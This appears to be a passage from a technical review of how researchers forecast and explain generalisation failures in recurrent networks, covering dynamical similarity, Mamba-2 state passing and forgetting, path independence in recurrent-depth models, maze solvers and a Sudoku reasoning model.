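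The measure depends on shape more than this suggests. If the second network turns at the same speed as the first but one of its axes is twice as long, d is 0.19, even though a suitable readout would give exactly the same outputs. A distance above zero can therefore reflect a harmless change of coordinates. Huang and colleagues checked for a different error, from sampling trajectories, by splitting each network's trajectories in two and comparing the halves. The distances between networks were on average about ten times as large as those between halves of the same network.

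### Similar dynamics and scattered errors

For their out-of-distribution test, Huang and colleagues doubled the length of the trials, except in delayed discrimination, where they doubled only the delay. They then took the standard deviation of the errors across the 50 networks in a group. This measures how much the size of the error varies between networks, but doesn't directly measure how large the errors are. If ten networks all have an error of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0. If five have an error of 0.01 and five an error of 0.21, the standard deviation is 0.10, but this second group generalises much better because its average error is only 0.11. Networks with equal errors can also respond in opposite ways, since outputs of 1 and −1 have the same squared error when the right output is 0.

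The researchers varied four factors. They made tasks more complex, mainly by adding input and output channels. They strengthened feature learning, so that networks relied more on features formed during training and less on those provided by their random starting weights. They also increased the number of units and added penalties that made the recurrent weights sparse or low-rank.

| Factor increased | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Spread of out-of-distribution errors |
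|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Network size | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Three of the four factors made both the dynamics on training inputs and the errors on longer trials more uniform. The fourth, stronger feature learning, made the dynamics more uniform but the errors more varied, so networks with similar dynamics do not necessarily generalise similarly. It also raised the average out-of-distribution error on delayed discrimination, sine waves and path integration. Huang and colleagues suspect that networks with stronger feature learning overfit the training distribution, but they leave open how dynamics and generalisation are connected.

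If one network passes a test on long sequences, another whose hidden states have nearly the same dynamics on training inputs may still fail it, so a result from one network can't be assumed to hold for similar networks.

The weights are no better as a guide. Networks trained on more complex tasks had errors that were closer together but weights that were further apart, even after the researchers matched the units of each pair as well as possible.

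The effect of network size in the table comes from experiments designed to hold feature learning constant as networks grew. Under standard settings, however, larger networks trained on the three-bit memory had more varied dynamics, probably because feature learning weakened in the widest ones. Another experiment, with GRUs on sine waves, confirmed the effects of task complexity on dynamics and weights but did not test the other factors.

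All of these results compare groups, so they do not identify which networks within a group will fail. The data would allow a more direct test. For each pair of networks, one could compare the distance between their dynamics with the difference between their errors on longer trials. One could also check whether networks whose dynamics are close to those of a network known to fail tend to fail too.

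### Choosing markers on some models and testing them on others

The closest example of such a forecast for individual models comes from image classifiers, which are not recurrent. Chou and colleagues, whose study the first section described, computed measures they call **markers** from the features in the last layer before classification. In that layer, the images of each class form a cloud of points.

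Their most successful markers come from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate such clouds. Suppose one projects the features onto a random subspace. The critical dimension N is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable with a probability of at least one half. For P classes,

N = P D / (Ψ (1 + 1/R²)),

where D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R their effective radius and Ψ a quantity between 0 and 1 that the researchers call utility. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. A low N means that the classes are easy to separate.

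Two models can separate the training classes equally well and still differ in these markers. With ten classes and R = 1, a model with D = 8 and Ψ = 0.8 and a model with D = 4 and Ψ = 0.4 both have N = 50. Chou and colleagues found that lower values of both D and Ψ went with worse performance on new classes, so they would expect the second model to transfer less well. They interpret the lower values as a sign that a model's features have become too specialised for the training classes.

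They found this pattern by training models of five architectures with two optimisers and many combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. A typical test trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and then used its features on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Models with almost identical accuracy on the familiar images could perform very differently on the new ones. D and Ψ correlated far more strongly with performance on the new images than did accuracy on the familiar ones or simple statistics of the features.

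The baselines were stronger than in the recurrent studies. Besides accuracy, they included the participation ratio, the sparsity and covariance of the features, measures of how far the features of each class had collapsed towards a single point, and average output confidence with two related scores. The final test on publicly available models was also harder than holding out a tenth of one population, because other people had trained those models with different methods and preprocessing.

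They predict a milder outcome than the failures discussed here. In this kind of transfer test, researchers usually keep a model's features and train a new linear readout for the new classes, so poor performance means the features are of little use for the new task. A recurrent network that loses count on a long sequence, however, fails with its original readout.

A recurrent version could follow the same procedure but would need different markers, because the existing ones describe clouds of points and leave out how one state leads to the next. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a similarity measure that ignores the order of the states did not respond to the four factors as consistently as the dynamical one. Promising markers for failures on longer sequences would be the largest eigenvalues, the drift in the stored value and the number of stable states.

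## Experiments that change the hidden states during training

If a reading of hidden states correlates with failure across many networks, both may have a common cause. For example, some random starting weights might lead both to hidden states with few dimensions and to good length generalisation. The number of dimensions would then help predict which networks generalise, but reducing it in another network might not improve generalisation. Researchers can test this by changing which states a network visits during training, or how many dimensions those states can use, while keeping everything else the same, and checking whether generalisation changes too.

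Such experiments provide stronger evidence than correlation, but they do not completely isolate the effect of the states. Changing the states during training also changes the learned weights, so the networks differ in how they update and read their states as well as in which states they visit.

### Steady inputs and brief cues

Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, trained networks of 200 units to respond after 3 or 6 seconds. In one version of the task, a constant input specified the interval, at 0.75 throughout a short trial and 0.25 throughout a long one. In the other, one of two cues appeared briefly at the start of the trial. Both versions required the same outputs, and the researchers trained 20 networks on each.

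They then tested the networks on inputs between the trained ones. Networks with the steady input produced intermediate intervals. When the other networks received a mixture of the two cues, their responses clustered near 3 or 6 seconds, and with some mixtures they switched at random between these two intervals.

A simple timer shows how this can happen. Suppose a value rises from 0 at a constant speed, and the network responds when it reaches 1. If a steady input c sets the speed to 1/12 + c/3, the trained inputs of 0.75 and 0.25 give 3 and 6 seconds, and an input of 0.5 gives 4 seconds. A brief cue cannot control the speed after it ends. It only sets the state from which the network continues on its own. If the two trained trajectories attract nearby states, a mixed cue puts the network in the basin of one or the other, and near the boundary noise determines which.

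To check that the input's duration mattered, Zhou and colleagues also trained networks with a brief version of the steady input, and the responses became more categorical. Removing the separate start signal from the steady version made little difference.

The hidden states also differed between the two versions, but the difference appeared only when the researchers compared the two intervals. During a single interval, the units became active one after another in both versions. With the steady input, they became active in the same order in both intervals, as if the network followed one sequence at two speeds. With the brief cues, the two sequences had much less in common. This comparison uses only trained conditions, so a researcher could make it before trying an unfamiliar input. However, it separated two versions of a task, and it may not separate good networks from bad ones within a version.

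The test inputs also lay between the trained values. Going beyond them is harder. With the simple timer, an input of 0 gives 12 seconds, and at −0.25 the timer stops. Categorical responses are not always failures, since software that distinguishes a double click from two single clicks should not produce anything in between.

### Extrapolating to new intervals

*Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* describes the geometry behind this kind of speed control. Changing the level of a steady input shifts the trajectory sideways in state space, and the state then follows a path of the same shape at a different speed. An input level outside the trained range therefore takes the network to unfamiliar states, and a measure such as Mahalanobis distance could flag an error even if the network's timing is right.

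Beiran and colleagues studied steady inputs in networks whose recurrent weight matrix has rank 3. Such a matrix is a sum of three terms,

W = ℓ₁r₁ᵀ + ℓ₂r₂ᵀ + ℓ₃r₃ᵀ,

so whatever the hidden state is, the recurrent weights can push it only along the three directions ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃. The task was to measure an interval and reproduce it later. According to Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, the rank-3 networks performed and extrapolated better when they also received a steady input that depended on the interval. Described in this way, the result shows the benefit of the input and not of the low rank, which was the same with and without it. The input also carried information about the interval, which may have made the task easier.

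Costacurta and colleagues let the network control its own speed instead. They added a second, slower network of 5 units that produces three numbers between 0 and 1, and each number multiplies one of the three terms in W. In a simplified linear version, activity along direction k decays at the rate

(1 − sₖ)/τ,

where sₖ is the multiplier and τ the main network's own time constant. With τ = 10, as in their experiments, activity fades with a time constant of 10 when sₖ is 0, 100 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.99. The small network can therefore keep some parts of the main network's activity going while others fade.

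The researchers trained ten networks with the added controller and ten ordinary rank-3 networks with a matching number of parameters. Each network learned to reproduce four intervals as ramps of the right duration, and the researchers then tested it on shorter and longer intervals. The networks with the controller had consistently lower errors on new intervals, but also on trained ones, so part of their advantage may simply be better learning. All the networks received three cues but not the steady input that Beiran and colleagues used, so the experiment does not show which form of speed control extrapolates better.

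They also intervened after training by holding each multiplier near its initial value while the network ran. Performance got worse in every case, and with s₃ fixed the network could no longer adjust the slope of its ramp. Because the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that s₃ controls the timing.

Restricting a network to fewer dimensions can make it harder to train. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, Godin and Thivierge (2026) confined a network's activity to a few fixed dimensions and found that FORCE, a common training method, could no longer train it to produce a sine wave.

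### Was the bottleneck necessary?

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) claim that a low-dimensional bottleneck was necessary for generalisation in their task. Each training sequence came from one of three systems of equations with three variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz system. A random projection turned the three variables into ten noisy signals, and the network had to predict the next value of each. The researchers tested it on new projections of the same systems and on three systems absent from training.

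The network was a reservoir computer with 500 recurrent units whose weights stayed fixed. A trainable linear layer, the bottleneck, condensed the 500 activities into a smaller set of numbers, and a linear readout turned these into predictions. Without the bottleneck, the network learned the training data but failed on new projections and new systems, and adding the bottleneck enabled it to generalise to both.

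The word "necessary" is based on this comparison, but the printed equations support a narrower claim. The bottleneck receives the reservoir's states but sends nothing back, so given the same input, a reservoir goes through the same hidden states with or without a bottleneck. Reading those states therefore cannot distinguish the version that generalises from the version that fails, because the two differ only in how they use the states.

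The bottleneck also worked best with a width of ten, the number of signals, rather than three, the number of underlying variables. Three is too few because a fixed linear readout of three numbers can only produce predictions in one three-dimensional subspace, and each new projection puts the signals in a different one. But a bottleneck of width ten does not restrict the predictions. Turning 500 activities into ten predictions takes a 10 × 500 matrix, and a layer of width ten followed by a 10 × 10 readout can reproduce any such matrix.

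The network without a bottleneck could therefore have represented the same solution, but it did not learn it. Its readout was fitted by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), whereas the bottleneck was trained by gradient descent over 100 passes with changing projections. A fairer test of whether the bottleneck is necessary would train the full 10 × 500 matrix by gradient descent on the same projections. Rajpal and Goodman leave it to future work to determine whether networks can generalise here without a compressed representation.

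They also propose a measure of the states that tracks generalisation. They reduce the bottleneck's activity to its first three principal components, V, and compute

Ψ = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σᵢ I(Yᵢ(t); V(t+1)),

where Yᵢ is the activity of reservoir unit i, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Ψ is high when V predicts its own next value well and the individual units do not. During training, Ψ first fell and then rose, while the training error fell steadily. In the trained networks, the better V predicted itself, the smaller the prediction error.

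That link is less surprising because the task is to predict the next step, so a V that follows the signals accurately will also tend to predict its own next value. The analysis also included the held-out systems, so it does not show that Ψ measured on familiar inputs predicts errors on unfamiliar ones. Among networks trained at the same level of difficulty, ordinary test error, measured on new projections of familiar systems, had a correlation of only 0.03 with error on new systems.

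Another limitation is that the network always received the true signals and predicted one step ahead. It could not run on its own predictions, which would have let small errors feed into later steps.

### The state of Mamba-2

In recurrent language models, researchers can change the states that training covers without restricting their dimensions. Mamba-2, the model in most of these experiments, has many layers, each with several heads that work in parallel. A head's state is a matrix h. For every token (a word or part of a word), the head updates it by

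h(t) = α(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t).

The number α(t) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks everything already stored. The head multiplies the column B(t) by the row x(t) and adds the resulting matrix to its state. B(t) works like an address, and x(t) like the content to store there. To read the state, the head multiplies it by another row, C(t). If C(t) matches an earlier address, the result contains the content stored there. The model computes α, B, x and C from its current input, so it can learn to keep some tokens longer than others.

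The state is large. In the version with 780 million parameters, it contains 19.3 million numbers in total.

### Carrying states over from other texts

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measure performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. They define a model as generalising to a longer text if its perplexity never rises above its lowest value within the training length. They report a training length of 2,048 tokens for the official Mamba-2 models, whose perplexity increases on much longer texts.

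In the version with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state's entries also almost doubles between token 2,048 and token 8,192, mainly because of a few heads. According to the **unexplored states hypothesis**, the model fails on long texts because it has adapted to the limited range of states that short texts produce, and long texts lead to states outside that range.

More training can make a model worse on texts longer than its training sequences. A model with 85 million parameters, trained on 1,024-token sequences, failed on longer texts only after it had seen at least 7.5 times the data that a standard rule recommends for its size. Improvement within the training length therefore does not reliably predict how a model will perform on longer texts.

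Since the states and the perplexity both change with length, their correlation alone cannot establish the hypothesis. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore continued training the official models for 100 steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training, with starting states other than the usual zero. They tried four kinds:

| Starting state during the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
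|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slight improvement | no success | no success |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | large improvement | large improvement | no success |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence (**state passing**) | generalises to 32,000 tokens | generalises to 32,000 tokens | generalises to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | generalises to 32,000 tokens | generalises to 32,000 tokens | generalises to 32,000 tokens |

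The random-noise runs also had 100 extra training steps, so extra training alone does not repair the larger models. Fitting the noise to real states helps more, but each entry is still drawn independently, so the resulting states can combine values that are each ordinary in ways that never occur in real text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that this matters more in larger models.

State passing worked about as well as continuing the same text, so the model does not have to learn connections between distant parts of a text. Training it from realistic starting states is enough. After 500 steps of training with state passing, the model generalised to 128,000 tokens.

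State passing exposes the model to long histories even though each sequence is short. Each batch starts from the final state of the previous batch, which in turn started from the one before, except that the procedure resets the state to zero one time in ten. Once these chains have built up, a final state comes after about ten sequences, or 20,000 tokens, on average, and about a fifth of final states come after at least 32,000 tokens. By the end of the extra training, the model has therefore explored the states it reaches after 32,000 tokens, as the hypothesis requires.

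As the first section noted, the repaired model's states are larger than the original's, so a large norm alone does not indicate failure. After token 2,048, the spread of the repaired model's states stays roughly constant, while the spread of the original's nearly doubles. A monitor that applied one norm threshold to both models would tend to flag the repaired one. Comparing each model's states with its own states at the end of the training length would work better.

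However, state passing both trained the model on a wider range of states and altered the update so that the states stopped drifting. The experiment therefore does not show whether the model learned to handle drifted states or to avoid them. Drift is also of limited use as a forecast in language models, because measuring it requires a long text, and the same text supplies the correct next tokens needed to measure perplexity directly.

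A model could also achieve low perplexity on long texts by ignoring everything except the last 2,048 tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu checked for this with passkey retrieval, in which the model has to find a five-digit number in long filler text. After 1,000 steps of training on 2,048-token examples with fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. In a copying task, a small model trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27 per cent of characters correctly at length 300, and 47 per cent when its training included state passing.

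### Failing to forget

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that Mamba-2's state is too large for the length of its training texts, so the model can store almost everything and never learns to forget. On a longer text, the stored tokens interfere with one another.

An address in Mamba-2 has 128 entries, so at most 128 addresses can be at right angles to each other. If addresses were random and the head kept every token in full, reading one of n tokens would return its content plus interference about √(n/128) times as large. The interference would be about as large as the content at 128 tokens and eight times as large at 8,192. With α = 0.99, old tokens fade, and interference for the latest token levels off at about 0.6 times the content. A trained model's addresses should overlap less than random ones, but the model must still forget at some point.

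Chen and colleagues plotted eight heads in one layer and found that three retained over 99.7 per cent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, 69 per cent would remain after a million. This measurement needs only texts of the training length, so it could be used to forecast whether a model will generalise to longer texts, if models that generalise turned out to retain less.

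They also made trained models forget, without retraining them. One method multiplied every α by 0.9999 and every B by 0.75. The first multiplier reduces an old contribution to 44 per cent of its usual size after 8,192 tokens and to 4 per cent after 32,000. Another method used the linearity of the update to remove everything older than the last r tokens:

h(t) − α(t−r+1) ⋯ α(t) h(t−r).

Both methods improved predictions on long texts, although the multipliers made predictions on short texts worse. Because the weights were unchanged, this is strong evidence that old content in the state contributes to the failure. But removing old content also makes the state more like the states that short texts produce, so the result fits the unexplored states hypothesis equally well.

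In further experiments, Chen and colleagues trained models of several sizes on texts of different lengths. Models of each size generalised only when the training texts were longer than a threshold, which grew linearly by about 5,200 tokens for every million numbers in the state. The fitted line gives a threshold of about 95,000 tokens for the 780-million-parameter model, but they could not confirm this. That model still generalised poorly at the training lengths they tried below 128,000 tokens, and they lacked the resources to train on longer texts. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss on texts of a million tokens stayed below twice its maximum loss within the training length. The threshold is therefore for generalisation, which they explain by forgetting.

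State passing is awkward for a strict version of this account, because it repaired the same model with sequences of only 2,048 tokens. The conflict is not decisive. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's figure shows success up to 32,000 tokens, a much easier standard than a million. Moreover, state passing may itself teach forgetting, since what the state contains from an unrelated text is of little use for predicting the new one. (The two groups even disagree about the official models' training length, which Chen and colleagues give as 8,000 tokens.)

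### Forgetting too much

Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, blame the opposite problem. They examined the channels of the original Mamba model, which was trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, and found that most drew only on nearby text. Others, which they call global channels, drew on the whole training length. On texts of 16,000 tokens, the global channels did not draw on the beginning, because the information they had stored from it had decayed too far.

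The decay is exponential, so if a channel keeps 99.9 per cent of its contents at each token, 13.5 per cent of the first token's contribution remains after 2,000 tokens and about a ten-millionth after 16,000. Ye and colleagues therefore make the global channels skip the tokens that would change them least. At a skipped token, the channel neither decays nor stores anything. They choose the cut-off for skipping so that the total decay over the long text matches the usual decay over a text of the training length. In the example, where every token causes the same decay, the channel would have to skip seven out of every eight tokens.

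The method needs no retraining and improved results on long texts. On long books, the perplexity of the unmodified models rose above 40 after 10,000 tokens, while with token skipping it stayed below 20 up to 60,000. On a collection of 13 long-text tasks, average accuracy rose from 8.4 to 17.3 per cent for a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 8.2 to 17.3 per cent for a similar Mamba-2 model. Ye and colleagues used the same collection to choose the method's settings, so the accuracies with token skipping are probably somewhat too high.

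The setting for the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model casts doubt on the explanation. It counts a channel as global if the channel retains more than 10⁻³⁰ of the first token's contribution over the training length of 2,000 tokens. A channel at that threshold loses about 63 per cent of its contents every 29 tokens, so it loses nearly all information about the beginning of a text long before the end of a training sequence. Any benefit from skipping tokens in such channels therefore cannot come from preserving a memory that they would otherwise keep for 2,000 tokens.

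### Telling the accounts apart

The three accounts differ in what they imply about the hidden states on long texts:

| Account | Contribution of early tokens | Change in the states | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplored states | may be large or small | the distribution moves away from the training states | training on the new states, or preventing the move |
| Failure to forget | stays large | stored contents pile up and interfere | removing old contents |
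| Excessive decay | shrinks towards zero | information about early text disappears | slowing the decay |

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured the influence of early tokens by comparing a model's prediction after a full text with its prediction when the first t tokens were missing. For texts four times the training length, leaving out the earliest tokens greatly changed the predictions of models that failed to generalise, most clearly in Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters. State passing reduced this influence. Both findings are consistent with a failure to forget and hard to reconcile with excessive decay as the main cause.

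The way these models fail also suggests that the decay of early information is not the whole cause. Decay can explain why a model misses a fact from the beginning of a book, but a model that had only lost early information would behave as if it had read just the recent part of the text. Its perplexity would level off, and it would still recall recent tokens. Instead, perplexity rises sharply, and Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2 cannot retrieve even a recent passkey when the text is too long.

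Token skipping may then improve perplexity for a different reason from the one Ye and colleagues emphasise. It stores fewer tokens, which reduces interference, and it also keeps the state closer to the states seen in training. They describe it as a way to make the statistics of long inputs match those of familiar ones.

It is harder to choose between unexplored states and a failure to forget, because failing to forget may be what leads the model into unexplored states. Chen and colleagues found that the mean and variance of some heads changed sharply beyond the training length, and that a few channels accounted for most of the increase in variance. They measured this on input made up entirely of line breaks, which is unusual text at any length, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also traced the drift to particular heads.

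These heads could be used to test the two accounts within one model. On a long text, a researcher could reset some heads to the states they would have after reading only the last 2,048 tokens, leave the other heads alone, and measure the perplexity. If interference from old tokens is the cause, resetting the heads that retain the most should lower the perplexity, whether or not their states look unusual. If unfamiliar states are the cause, resetting the heads whose states have drifted furthest from training should lower it, however much those heads retain. The test needs a model in which some heads retain a great deal without drifting, because it could not separate the accounts if the same heads did both.

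## Networks that reason by repeated updates

In most of the networks discussed so far, each update brought a new piece of input, such as a word or a pulse. A **recurrent-depth model** receives the whole problem at once and updates its hidden state many times while the problem stays the same. If x is the problem, the update is

h(k+1) = F(h(k), x),

where k counts steps of computation instead of positions in a sequence. Researchers can train such a network on small mazes with 30 updates each, then give it a large maze and 1,000 updates.

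Distance from the training states is less informative here. A new maze changes x, and therefore the whole update, so the state will normally take values it never took in training. Where repeated updates lead the state, and whether the readout gives the right answer there, matter more.

### Forgetting the starting state

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, appear to have been the first to test systematically how this long-run behaviour relates to success on harder problems. They call a network **path independent** on an input if it ends in the same limiting behaviour from every starting state. For example, the update h → (h+1)/2 is path independent because every starting value leads to 1, but h → h+1 is not, because its value after any number of steps depends on the starting value.

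The one-unit counter in the first section used the same update for each "a" and became inaccurate at high counts. A counter must not lose information about its starting state, because its state is the only record of the input so far. A recurrent-depth model can still work after losing that information if it receives x again at every update, which researchers call **input injection**. Without input injection, a path-independent network would reach the same final state for every problem.

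To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues use the **asymptotic alignment score**:

1. Run the network on each problem from its usual starting state, often zero, and store the final state.
2. Run it on each problem again, this time starting from the final state of a different problem.
3. For each problem, compute the cosine similarity of the two final states, u · v / (||u|| ||v||), and average the results.

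Suppose a network's final states for two problems are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it then works on the first problem starting from (0, 1). The similarity is 1 if it returns to (1, 0), 0 if it stays at (0, 1), and 0.71 if it stops halfway, at (0.5, 0.5).

The score tests only starting states taken from other problems, so Anil and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for starting states that would make the network fail. On 13 by 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 kept that score and solved every maze from the states the search found. For another network, the search reduced the score from 0.32 to 0.09 and the accuracy from 87 per cent to zero.

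### Alignment and accuracy on longer strings

Most of the detailed experiments used prefix sums, in which the network must output, for every bit in a string, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Anil and colleagues trained the networks on 32-bit strings with either 6 or 32 updates. The networks also differed in learning rate, weight scaling and how they computed the final state, since some used a numerical solver to search for a fixed point instead of repeating the update. Anil and colleagues then tested them on strings of 16 to 256 bits with 512 solver steps.

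Networks with higher alignment scores were much more accurate. The relation also held at each string length separately, and on mazes, blurred digits, matrix inversion and a task on graphs. It was clearest when the networks ran for many updates. With only as many updates as in training, all of them did very poorly on long strings.

These networks differed in many ways that could affect both the score and the accuracy, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of them with three changes to the training:

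| Change in training | Alignment score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start half the examples from random noise and half from zero | higher | higher |
| Vary the number of updates at random | higher | higher |
| Penalise similar final states for the same input | lower | lower |

The random starting states provide the cleanest evidence. Varying the number of updates also gave some networks practice with much longer runs, which could help for other reasons. The penalty makes the task harder, because the network has to reach different states from different starts and still read the same answer from each.

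Some networks trained with random starting states and only six updates had not finished computing by the sixth, and did poorly even on 32-bit strings. With many more updates, they reached perfect accuracy at that length and nearly perfect accuracy on longer strings. In the previous section, random noise worked much less well as a starting state for Mamba-2, probably because Mamba-2's state has to carry the preceding text, whereas a network with input injection can discard the noise without losing anything.

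### Correct answers from a state that keeps moving

A network can be path independent even if its state never settles. A network that Anil and colleagues examined ended in a limit cycle on many mazes and still gave the right path. The cycles were small, with the state moving by about 1.5 per cent of its own length at each step on 25 by 25 mazes. The network solved 99.98 per cent of mazes with simple repetition and 99.97 per cent with a solver that led to different limiting behaviour.

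Larger cycles could make the alignment score misleading. If a state alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), two runs may stop at opposite points of the same cycle and have a similarity of zero, although both have the same limiting behaviour.

For individual problems, the researchers used the 12 networks trained with random starting states. Alignment and accuracy were usually both high when the state reached a fixed point or a small cycle, and both were low when it diverged. The size of the last step separates these cases less well, because it is also above zero for harmless cycles.

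The score could therefore serve as the kind of warning sought in the first section. It can be computed on an unfamiliar problem without knowing the right answer, though this requires running the network at least twice. However, Anil and colleagues did not compare the score with output confidence.

### Networks that settle equally well and generalise differently

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains evidence against using the score to choose between similar networks. The researchers trained 64 looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, to perfect accuracy on two simple tasks, including the prefix-sum task. On longer inputs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent overall, and from 10 to 95 per cent among networks that differed only in their random seed.

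Measurements taken near the end of a run did not explain these differences. For example, leaving out a single update never spoiled a correct answer in any of the 50 networks with enough solved inputs to test. This would be expected of a network that has already settled, because another update changes nothing at a fixed point, however the network reached it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each position's **convergence time**, the first update after which its answer no longer changes. They trained networks to read a series of rearrangements of four objects and report the combined rearrangement after each one. Correct answers spread from the beginning of the sequence at a constant speed that matched what training required. Networks trained with one update per symbol solved one more position at each update, and those trained with half as many updates solved two more per update.

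The speed at which correct answers spread determines the minimum number of updates a long sequence needs. At one position per update, 64 symbols need at least 64 updates. But even with ample updates, correct answers spread over only 19 per cent of a 64-symbol sequence in the faster networks, compared with 98 per cent in the slower ones.

In three comparisons of 16 seeds each, measures based on convergence time predicted which networks would generalise, while path independence and measures of the final state did not. This may conflict less with Anil and colleagues' findings than it appears to. Their networks varied in depth and other settings, and some never settled, so there were large differences for the path independence score to detect. There is little difference to detect when nearly all the networks settle.

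Extra updates can also reduce accuracy. On 32-symbol sequences, one group of networks trained on a tight budget got 38 per cent of positions right after 4 updates and 97 per cent after 16, but only 78 per cent after 48. Researchers call this decline **overthinking**.

### Larger mazes, new starting points and loops

A longer string is a harder problem of the same kind, but problems can also be unfamiliar in ways that no number of updates will fix. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) found this with two existing maze solvers. DT-Net, by Bansal and colleagues, repeats its update a chosen number of times, while PI-Net, from the work on path independence, looks for a fixed point. Both had been trained on 50,000 9-by-9 mazes that had no loops and always started at a dead end.

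Knutson and colleagues changed these three properties:

- **Size:** DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 when it had 3,000 updates. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but noticeably worse above 59 by 59.
- **Starting point:** when the start could be anywhere, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100 per cent to 72 for DT-Net and 94 for PI-Net. Both did worse the more passages led away from the start.
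- **Loops:** both failed on every maze with a loop, because their answers always included the loop as well as a path.

The researchers added loops by opening each wall with a small probability. A 9 by 9 maze has 16 walls that could open, so at a probability of 4 per cent, about 52 per cent of mazes have no loops (0.96¹⁶). A network that fails on every maze with a loop can therefore solve at most about half of the mazes.

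Knutson and colleagues compare DT-Net's behaviour to dead-end filling, a method that repeatedly blocks every passage that leads nowhere, apart from the start and the finish. In a maze without loops, only the path remains. No square on a loop ever becomes a dead end, so the loop remains too, and the method stops with a wrong answer. The networks' answers on these mazes likewise stopped changing within 30 updates. (The comparison does not explain the failures with new starting points, since dead-end filling would solve those mazes.)

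The loops may not be a fair test, because the training mazes all had a single path and the networks could not learn what to do with two. A person would probably choose the shorter one. The failures still show that a network can reach a stable answer that is wrong.

### Alternating states that solve the maze

To study long-run behaviour, Knutson and colleagues recorded the hidden states from updates 3,001 to 3,400 for 100 mazes of each size up to 69 by 69. They used **persistent homology**, which counts the clusters and loops in a set of points that remain visible over a wide range of scales. One cluster without a loop means that the state has settled at a fixed point. Two clusters mean that it alternates between two places, or between two loops if each cluster forms a loop.

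PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze. DT-Net reached one on only 17 of the 9 by 9 mazes and on none of the larger ones, where 73 to 86 out of 100 runs alternated between two points and most of the rest alternated between two loops.

Yet of the two networks, only DT-Net solved the mazes of every size. PI-Net's accuracy had already declined at 69 by 69, where all its runs still ended at a fixed point, so some of those fixed points presumably gave a wrong path. A fixed point is therefore neither necessary for a correct answer nor enough to guarantee one. The two networks differ in many respects, so this comparison doesn't show that alternating helps.

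The hidden state has far more dimensions than the output, so many different states give the same path, and the state can alternate without changing the answer. A monitor that waits for the state to stop moving would never accept DT-Net's answers on large mazes. Comparing each state with the one two updates earlier would detect the alternation between two points. Checking whether the answer has stopped changing would cover both kinds.

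The researchers report this analysis only for changes in size, not for new starting points or loops. They say it is unclear how the limiting behaviour relates to accuracy or to robustness against other shifts.

### Sudoku grids that settle in the wrong place

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), Ren and Liu examine stable wrong answers more closely in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a recurrent-depth model trained on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and rearranged versions of them. HRM solves 55 per cent of new puzzles of the same difficulty.

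Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly with each update, but this average conceals what happens on a single puzzle. There the error drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many updates and then may fall to zero almost at once. By plotting the hidden states on two principal components, Ren and Liu found four patterns:

- The state reaches the solution within a few updates.
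- It lingers around one point for a long time, then leaps to the solution.
- It wanders or oscillates without finding anything.
- It converges to a fixed point where the answer is wrong.

For one of the puzzles on which the network lingered, they restarted it from many points on the plotted plane. States near the correct fixed point reached it in one or two updates. States nearer the wrong fixed point went to that one and stayed for a long time, some permanently. A sharp boundary separated the two regions, much like the one between the basins of the three-bit memory.

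Ren and Liu also asked what makes the wrong point attractive. They count how often a digit repeats within a row, column or box:

E = Σ max(count − 1, 0),

where the sum runs over all nine digits in all the rows, columns and boxes. In a finished grid, changing one 5 to a 3 puts a second 3 in its row, its column and its box, so E rises from 0 to 3. On the way from the wrong fixed point to the right one, E first rose slightly and then fell to zero. The network behaved as if it were reducing the number of conflicts and had got stuck in a shallow dip. Ren and Liu think it would be premature to claim that it actually minimises E.

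If the network gets stuck because of where it starts, a different starting point should sometimes work. Adding noise to the hidden state usually made the network unstable, so the puzzles were relabelled instead. Exchanging all the 1s and 2s, for example, gives an equivalent puzzle that is new to the network. With nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and a majority vote among the runs that finished, accuracy rose from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Including votes from ten saved versions of the network and changing its training data raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent.

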